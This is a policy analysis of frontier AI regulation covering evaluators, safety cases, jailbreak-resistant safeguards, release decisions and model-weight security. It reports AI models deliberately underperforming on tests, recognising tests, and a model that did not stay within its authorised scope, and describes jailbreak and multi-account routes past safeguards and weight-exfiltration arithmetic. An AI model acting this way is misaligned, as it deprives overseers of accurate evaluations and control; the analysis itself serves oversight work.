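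The Code has two exceptions to the duty to use outside evaluators, one of which is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. This exception applies only if the developer foresees no materially different route to harm, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference would materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

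This exemption is reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, and a model that clearly advances the frontier shouldn't qualify. But it has two weak points. Unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, any model already on the market when the drafters published the chapter in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's process. A developer could also release a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, and claim the exemption every time. Under the Code, the developer justifies each claim to the AI Office, but no rule clearly stops small increases from adding up. Comparing every model in the series with the last one that outsiders tested would close this gap.

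The other exception is for a developer that searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and good information security. Few organisations are likely to have all of these for biological weapons, so some developers will search in good faith and find nobody. Others might find nobody because they offered poor terms. The developer has to explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions for the exception, and the AI Office would do well to ask what terms the developer offered and who turned them down.

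Government testers have access to secrets that neither group can use. To test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, a company has to use a substitute for the classified material, but a government can use the material itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives this as a reason for state bodies to do their own evaluations. In its first year, it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

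AISI has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on developers' cooperation. But legal power to test models is of little use to an agency without staff who know how to test them. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter held AISI up as an example for the EU. They credited its success in hiring from leading AI companies to pay that was unusually high for government, fast recruitment and its own head-hunting team. They also urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that without better recruitment the talent would go elsewhere.

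### Early access for the American government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has signed voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CAISI assesses a model's capabilities and their implications for national security, according to CSIS.

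On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that added a second route, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A developer that takes part submits its model for evaluation. If the model reaches the benchmark's threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, but the order gives no criteria for the choice.

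Earlier drafts of the executive order allowed the government 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one unsigned draft would also have made the process mandatory. The final order encourages early access but does not require it, and expressly disclaims any licensing or preclearance regime, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes.

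The order's maximum of 30 calendar days is only slightly longer than the 20 business days that the Code sets as a minimum for most tests. Thirty days would be long enough for a set of hacking challenges but far too short for anything like the laboratory trial. The classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its biological capabilities could fall outside the arrangement.

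| Tester | Access | Time | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff, under the EU Code | Adequate for the tests, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | At least 20 business days for most risks | The company decides |
| Outside evaluators, under the EU Code | The same standard | The same standard | None; the developer reports whether and how their findings informed its decision |
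| CAISI, under its agreements | As each company agrees | As each company agrees | None |
| US agencies, under the June 2026 order | Early access to models that meet a classified cyber threshold, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days | None |
| UK AISI | As each company agrees | As each company agrees | None |

None of the outside testers in the table can stop a release, but the American government has other ways to act against a company. CSIS reports that ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used an export control directive to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for people who are not US citizens. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that if the government helps choose who gets early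 access, it could use that role against companies in conflict with the administration.

Secrecy makes that concern harder to dismiss. The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. But the government could publish who decides, on what grounds, how long a review may last and how a company can object, all without revealing the tests.

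On the day the order was signed, OpenAI went beyond its provisions by calling for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI. The Decoder observes that this would favour large, well-funded companies, as most expensive requirements do. The proposal is still fairly modest if it stops at testing. A mandatory test would give the government the same information about every covered developer, including those that now decline to take part. Whether CAISI should also be able to block a release is a separate question, which depends on what the developer must do after a bad result.

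### Arguing from the results

A safety case supplies the argument needed to connect test results to a conclusion about safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other safety-critical industries later adopted it.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model through its own servers and claims that the release won't significantly help novices make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model is unable to help, citing 60 failed attempts. It would also have to show that the tasks resembled the real ones, that testers drew out the model's full ability, and that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. Or it could argue that the safeguards will prevent misuse, citing the jailbreak tests. It would then need a reason to believe that malicious users won't find better jailbreaks than the testers did. Once the argument is written down, a reviewer can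 look for its weakest step and ask for more evidence there.

AI developers and researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that they have left out much of what makes it work. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. Work on frontier AI mostly produces an argument at deployment. By comparison, they write, aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not only because test flights were completed without a crash. They also criticise one published template that claims a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and offers evidence, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

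Their larger worry is "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made. A developer with a launch date has a strong incentive to write that kind of case. Another critic, Greenblatt, argues that writing safety cases is bad for developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Some researchers would have regulators review an opposing "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This is a weak argument against reviewing both, because a reviewer might still learn something from a risk case even if it can't replace the safety case.

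The comparison with aircraft is also limited because AI developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does, whereas an aerospace engineer can usually explain why a design choice makes a part less likely to fail. The argument that a model is safe will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished product than it does in aviation. But developers make early choices that affect safety, such as whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data, or whether to use a design whose reasoning people can't read. If a company began its safety case before training, it would have to justify those choices while it could still change them.

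Signatories to the Code already produce something close to a safety case. Their report to the AI Office must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report. Signatories must also keep assessing the model throughout its life, which partly addresses the complaint that safety arguments appear only at deployment.

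If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it can let the developer send the full report up to 15 business days after the model goes on the market. The interim report has to contain the justification but not the test results or the outside evaluators' reports. The regulator may therefore have the developer's argument without most of the evidence for it for as long as three weeks after release. A legislature that wanted a safety case to inform the decision to release would have to require both the argument and the evidence some weeks before the launch.

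## Choosing safeguards and deciding on release

If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, or cannot rule it out, the developer has to choose safeguards, check that they work and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer can then release the model to everyone, restrict it to certain users or functions, or delay or cancel the release.

### Choosing safeguards

The EU Code requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attack. Its examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, screening inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages, starting with vetted users.

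In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan that combined several of these in layers, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. Access controls match the safeguards to the type of customer. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to spot dangerous text, screen requests and answers in real time. In a slower check afterwards, a cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. When this check or an outside researcher finds a new jailbreak, staff fix the weakness and retrain the classifiers. Anthropic switched on safeguards of this kind in May 2025.

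Classifiers work well for blocking requests about biological weapons because very few customers have a good reason to ask for the most dangerous details. They work less well for cyberattacks because people looking for flaws in their own software make much the same requests as attackers. A filter strict enough to stop attackers would make the model useless to defenders, so it makes more sense to check who the customer is.

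Vetting customers does little if the danger comes from the model itself, for instance because it ignores limits on what it may do. The developer then has to reduce the model's access to other systems, watch its actions more closely, or retrain it.

Safeguards also inconvenience innocent users. Suppose customers hold 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in 1,000 would block about 10,000 a day to catch at most 10 dangerous ones. The developer will therefore be tempted to loosen the filter. A legal requirement could specify how much misuse the safeguards must stop and leave the developer to find the least annoying way to do so.

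### Testing safeguards against determined misuse

In the invented example from the testing stage, jailbreaks got dangerous guidance out of a safeguarded model in 4 of 50 trials, or 8%. Suppose that the company bans the user's account after one in five blocked attempts. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.2) ≈ 30%

If the same person can open five accounts, the chance rises to 84%.

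These figures can go into the earlier calculation of residual risk, where a model without safeguards added 8 in 10,000 to the annual risk of a mass attack and the regulator's limit was 1 in 10,000. The table assumes that people who get past the safeguards receive the model's full help and everyone else receives none.

| Jailbreak success per attempt | Accounts per person | Chance of getting through | Added risk per year | Verdict |
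|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 | 30% | 2.4 in 10,000 | Fails |
| 8% | 5 | 84% | 6.7 in 10,000 | Fails |
| 1% | 1 | 5% | 0.4 in 10,000 | Passes |
| 1% | 5 | 22% | 1.7 in 10,000 | Fails |

A filter that stops 99% of attempts can still fail if the company cannot tell that five accounts belong to one person. Testers would miss this if they examined only the filter, so they should attack the whole system, including the sign-up process.

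Real attackers also learn from failed attempts and share what works, which the calculation leaves out. One published jailbreak can let thousands of people get past the safeguards until the developer patches it. Developers should therefore test how quickly they detect and fix jailbreaks, as well as how hard jailbreaks are to find.

Anthropic has tried to automate part of this work. It aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty combined, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared an automated system with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and marked the goal as completed in October. An automated attacker has the advantage that it can run again every time the classifiers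 change. However, Anthropic judged the comparison itself, and doing better than several hundred bounty hunters does not show that the classifiers would withstand a government's experts.

### Judging the risk that remains

A developer could decide in advance how good its safeguards must be, for example by requiring that ten experts working for a month find no jailbreak that works across most dangerous questions. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended instead to promise to develop safeguards later, which leaves the standard undecided until shortly before launch.

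Companies mostly express their conclusions in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

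Setting out the claims separately makes it easier to see which one the conclusion depends on most, but readers can interpret the wording very differently. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 70% would put the chance of unmitigated harm at 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. With 5% and 55%, it would be 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3%, more than seven times as high. Even if Anthropic has good reasons to avoid numbers it cannot defend, it could publish the range its staff had in mind, so that a board or regulator would know roughly how much risk it was accepting.

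### Who decides

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a corporate governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with its policy. In some cases the company also needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that was set up to choose some of its directors. GovAI says both must approve the risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers.

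These people all work for or oversee a company that earns money from the release. Anthropic has also recently become a listed company, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Figures that AFP took from the prospectus show the commercial pressure to release. More than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, and the company had committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

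The EU Code covers the release decision in more detail than the state laws do. A signatory that cannot conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable must take steps to bring it to an acceptable level, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model.

The state laws do not specify what a developer must conclude in its review before deployment. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the 2026 amendments removed the ban.

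### Restricted and shelved models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The company's main policy did not require this. GovAI notes that Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from that policy two months earlier, and that even the old version only listed cyber operations as something to keep assessing.

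California could have acted if a wider release had broken Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks. But no state law sets a level of hacking ability above which a developer must restrict a model. The EU Code would have required Anthropic to justify a general release in Europe, and a restricted release was probably easier to justify. The law may therefore have influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, but it did not require it.

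OpenAI had made a more specific promise about Astra, because the top cyber tier in its legal framework matches the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had released Astra in September without the safeguards its legal framework required, California could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But OpenAI judged the safeguards itself, so a wider release on the same evidence might also have complied with the law.

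Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Limiting such a model to trusted customers would not have been enough, since it might exceed its instructions while working for them. No regulator is known to have ordered the decision. Under SB 53, OpenAI only had to follow its own framework on loss of control.

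Anthropic also delayed a model before training it. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would put off pre-training, usually the first stage of building a model, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he described the delay as a precaution to improve alignment and the protection of model weights, and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic's shares rose 8% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a delay doesn't always lower a company's share price.

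| Decision | Main danger | Legal duty that mattered most | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, restricted in April | Finding software flaws | Company's own framework under SB 53; EU Code | Anthropic |
| Astra, strongest cyber functions restricted in September | Cyberattacks | Company's own framework under SB 53; EU Code | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, release shelved in September | Exceeding its authorised scope | Company's own framework under SB 53 | OpenAI |
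| Anthropic's next models, training delayed in November | Theft of weights; misalignment | None that required a delay | Anthropic |

These decisions are good evidence that companies sometimes hold back when no law makes them. But outsiders mostly hear about such decisions when the company announces them or somebody leaks them. Releases that went ahead on weak evidence would be much harder to notice, so a list like this is little evidence of how often companies should have held back and didn't.

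### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (February 2026) removed that language.

The old pledge always had exceptions, which GovAI traces through the earlier versions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under the May 2025 version, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it only had to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

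Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The federal government had become less interested in safety rules, and one company probably could not meet the strictest standards alone. Anthropic could have defined those standards to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

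The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, the company can say that a risk is high and still go ahead, which should make its risk reports more candid.

Critics think Anthropic misled people about how firm its pledge was. Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of the new version at Anthropic, gives a personal defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. A commenter under the LessWrong copy recalls that in almost every conversation he had on the subject, Anthropic employees told him the policy *was* an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic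 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now think companies' safety commitments are worthless.

GovAI's reviewers were less worried about losing the pledge, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they think its removal makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have sent a much stronger signal than a report that the risk was too high but the company was proceeding anyway.

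Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and it paused in November. This freedom is still much weaker than a duty to pause, because outsiders can't complain if the company doesn't do so.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Other companies have kept similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

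Such clauses make sense for a single company, since withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere protects very few people. But one careless release can allow every other developer to relax its safeguards. OpenAI's conditions limit this risk, though OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

A state law that enforces company frameworks doesn't solve the problem. If the document a company names as its framework under SB 53 contains the clause, the company is still following its framework when it lowers safeguards as the clause allows. The state would have a case only if the company broke the clause's conditions or lied about the risk.

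Under its new policy, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective, provided that the cost is comparable.

### What a common legal minimum would change

Suppose two companies each have a model ready to release and could spend three months improving its safeguards. This table gives invented figures for one company's profit, in millions of dollars.

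| | Rival delays | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | 900 | 400 |
| Company releases now | 1,400 | 1,000 |

The company earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. Both will therefore release, and each will earn $1,000 million. If a law made both delay, each would earn $900 million. Delaying costs a company $600 million if it acts alone and $100 million if the law binds both.

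The law has to be strong enough to change a company's decision about when to release. A company that expected its rival to obey would still gain $500 million by releasing early, so a $1 million fine would not deter it. Preventing the early release would require either a power to stop it or a fine of more than $500 million, and the fine would need to be larger still if the company thought it might escape one.

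A common minimum would also not bind every competitor. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by only about four months on average, according to the AFP article on Anthropic's listing, and some of the leading open models are Chinese. If a company delays releasing a dangerous capability for a year, an open model without safeguards may offer it well before the year is over, which weakens the argument for very long delays. A delay of a few months can still be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the model has found.

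Even with a minimum, a company would still have a reason to avoid declaring that its model has crossed a threshold. If the law attaches expensive duties to that declaration, someone outside the company has to be able to check whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### Government powers to stop a model

The US government has already restricted access to particular models, though not under an AI safety law. The June export-control directive barred non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CSIS's analysis ends that month and does not show how long the block lasted.

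An export control is a poor substitute for a safety decision because it sorts users by nationality. It would cut off a British engineer protecting a hospital's computers but could let an American with bad intentions keep access. A company may also have few ways to object. If the government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, most of its decisions under that act would be exempt from the statute that courts normally use to review federal agencies.

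Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported on 11 September 2026 that a draft would impose a "duty of care" on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge the decision in federal court. Days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products.

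These reports rely on unnamed Senate aides and other people close to the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that nobody had published a text and that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. The negotiators apparently had not settled how much power the government would have. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that President Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules. Congress still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain when AP published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) on 4 December.

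Anthropic has circulated a narrower bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. After the June directive, Anthropic has an obvious interest in those limits.

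At the other extreme, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would also require government authorisation to develop qualifying advanced models and approval to deploy them. A new federal department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected, modified or disabled.

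Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine one that doesn't comply. The Commission does not approve models before release.

The main practical difference between these arrangements is what happens to the model while people are still arguing about it.

| Arrangement | Example | Who has to act | While the dispute lasts |
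|---|---|---|---|
| Company decides | State laws | The company | The model can stay on the market |
| Government orders a block, company can sue | Senate draft, as reported | The government, then the company | Probably off the market, unless a judge suspends the order |
| Government must ask a judge | Anthropic's draft | The government | On the market until the judge acts |
| Approval before release | Sanders and Casar's bill | The company, by applying | Off the market |

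An emergency power suits a model that the developer runs on its own servers, because an order can take effect within hours. It is nearly useless once the model's weights are public. A legislature that relies on emergency powers therefore also needs a way to act before a developer releases an open-weight model. The FRONTIER Act, another proposal, also provides for emergency orders.

### Approval before release

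Supporters of approval point out that the public bears much of the risk but has no say in the decision. A regulator that had to approve a model would see the evidence while it could still prevent harm, and a named official would be answerable for approving it. Approval would also protect careful companies from losing their market to less careful competitors. The Trump administration briefly considered something similar after Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which models would be released "after they've been proven safe", but the order that followed in June was voluntary.

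Delay is the most obvious drawback. For a company that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, a 30-day review takes up about a sixth of a model's most profitable period. The public would also have to wait for the benefits, because a model that helps attackers break into software can also help defenders repair it. No frontier model could currently meet a "proven safe" standard. The laboratory trial of novices showed that even a large, expensive study can be inconclusive, so an honest regulator would often have to decide without proof or refuse every model.

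The agency would also need its own experts to judge the evidence. If it had few, it would rely on the developer's account, and its approval might reassure the public more than it should. A developer could also cite that approval in its defense after an accident.

The risk of political misuse, already visible in the government's dispute with Anthropic, is harder to fix with money. An official who disliked a company could delay its application. Supporters can reply that the government already has powers it could misuse, including export controls, and that a statute with stated grounds, deadlines and appeals would constrain it more than the present arrangement. This is a better argument for defining the power carefully in law than for requiring official approval for every release.

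One compromise would follow American merger law. Companies planning a large merger generally have to notify the government and wait 30 days. Officials can demand more documents, which extends the wait, but they have to go to court to block the deal. Under a similar rule, a developer whose model had crossed a threshold would send the government its safety case and full test results 30 days before release. If officials did nothing, the release would go ahead. To stop it, they would have to persuade a judge that the model met the statute's grounds for blocking a release, and the judge could delay the release for a short, fixed period while deciding.

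Under this system the government would have the evidence in time to use it, but could not block a model by ignoring an application. Thirty days is too short for new biological trials, so the developer would need to share results earlier, from partly trained versions. Officials might also abuse demands for documents, so the statute should probably allow only one extension. A longer wait would be reasonable for open weights.

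## Protecting model weights and development systems

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A thief who takes the weights before launch can therefore bypass every later control. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but anyone who had stolen its weights could still have released it.

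Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a thief pays only for the theft and the computing power to run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves also lack companies' reputational, legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

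Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the same report. This is only slightly reassuring, because governments rarely publicize the most sophisticated attacks they discover. Leading models have also leaked, including one of Meta's in 2023 after the company shared it with outside researchers.

### The five RAND levels

Companies and officials mostly discuss weight security using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The scale defines each level by the attackers that a system would probably stop. RAND, a research organisation, developed it partly from interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

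| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
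| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another. Even if a company has excellent network security, its weights are still easy to steal if a researcher keeps a copy on a laptop.

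The experts disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data were worth the effort. At a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy one terabyte of model weights in 17 minutes. A limit of 100 kilobytes per second would increase that to about 116 days, giving the company time to notice. That limit might suit a research system that sends out only text. But a public service sending 50 tokens a second to each of 100,000 users, at about four bytes a token, needs 20 megabytes per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the weights in 14 hours.

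Researchers still use these levels but have made them more specific. In 2024, RAND described its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) comes closer to a standard. It sets out 262 security controls, adapted from a US government catalogue, and says companies can put them in place in six to 12 months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes work on a standard for the top level by more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip providers and data centre operators.

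RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds a parallel scale for the know-how behind a model. Such know-how is harder to protect than weights because an employee can give it away in a short conversation. On security, the state laws cover only weights.

### What companies promise and what they have achieved

| Framework | Security level | Capability that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own "ASL-3" protections or better | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons |
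| Anthropic, July 2026 | About SL4, as a recommendation for the whole industry | Help with novel weapons; automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | About SL2 | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | About SL3, rising to SL4 | Faster AI research, then full automation of it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Its own "High" standard | High capability in a tracked area |

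Google DeepMind's choice of SL2 for models that could help people build weapons is hard to defend. RAND says a system needs SL3 to stop attackers such as well-resourced terrorist organisations, and those groups are the most likely to want such a model.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is not quite the same as RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Stelling and colleagues quote an earlier version of Anthropic's policy that covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state attacks. A May 2025 revision excluded "sophisticated insiders", while SL3 covers insiders generally. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic only 10% for setting measurable security targets.

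There is little outside evidence of what companies have achieved. The Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the claim to two unnamed people and notes that Reuters could not verify it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes one named expert, former White House official Brianna Rosen, who said the companies were "not even fully" at that level.

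Anthropic's own account is consistent with this. Gupta reports that the company's August risk report called its protections insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. Anthropic also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the level required. It has little reason to invent a weakness in its own security, though saying that other leading developers share the weakness makes the admission less embarrassing.

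It is also too late to start improving security when a test shows that a model is dangerous, because the weights already exist by then. If a company at SL2 needs 6 to 12 months to reach SL3, it has to forecast its next model's abilities and start work before training. A framework should therefore set a date for reaching the next level, as well as the capability that requires it.

### Describing a practice or reaching a level

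SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Illinois and New York have similar provisions, but none of the three laws sets a required level of security.

A developer that truthfully states that it encrypts its weights, requires multifactor login and lets only authorized staff use the weights has a good argument that it has met California's requirement. But all three practices appear in RAND's benchmark for SL1, a security level that would probably stop only amateurs. The statement could be true even if 2,000 staff were authorized and some of them kept copies of the weights on their own computers.

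The EU Code goes further. A signatory must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its measures should stop, including outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. It must then put in place measures that meet the goal, though it may phase them in as the model becomes more capable. The Code lists measures such as:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
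- encryption of stored weights, and hardware that protects them while the model is running
- limits on who can reach the weights, with regular reviews of that access
- background checks on people who could obtain them
- independent security reviews and simulated attacks

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must also tell the AI Office how its measures meet the goal and how far they match standards or other guidance. The Code gives the RAND report as an example of such guidance.

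| | State laws | EU Code | A rule requiring SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | It described its practices and followed them | Its measures meet a goal that names the attackers | Crime syndicates and insiders would probably fail |
| Who chooses the attackers | The developer, if it names any | The developer, above a minimum | The legislature |
| Useful evidence | The framework and internal records | The listed measures and outside reviews | An inspection of controls and a realistic simulated attack |

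Even compliance with a rule requiring SL3 would not prove that a company was secure. An inspector can confirm that all 262 controls are in place, but a thief could still find a route that the controls do not cover. Simulated attacks provide further evidence. If hired experts reach the weights, the company's security has clearly failed. If they do not, the result is less informative, just as 60 failed attempts at a dangerous task do not prove a model harmless.

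SL3 is a sensible legal minimum for models that have crossed a weapons or cyber threshold. RAND says it is feasible within a year, and its interviewees disagreed much less about SL3 than about the two levels above it. A legislature should require both the controls and the simulated attack, and let companies replace a control if they can show that the substitute works as well.

### Insiders, suppliers and testing partners

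RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious threat but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a company could not be secure unless it cut the number to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A software interface reduces the conflict by letting researchers experiment on a model without being able to copy its weights.

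Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to show that even the insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use it to do catastrophic harm. This standard is demanding because someone would also have to check the people who approve exceptions to security rules.

OpenAI tightened internal access in 2025. Staff could discuss some projects only with cleared colleagues, and internal systems stayed offline unless someone approved a connection, according to Financial Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*.

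A supplier can expose a model even if nobody steals its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could use it for about two weeks without classifiers to block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, which would have been impossible if the contractors had copied the weights. But contractors with bad intentions would already have had about two weeks of nearly unrestricted use.

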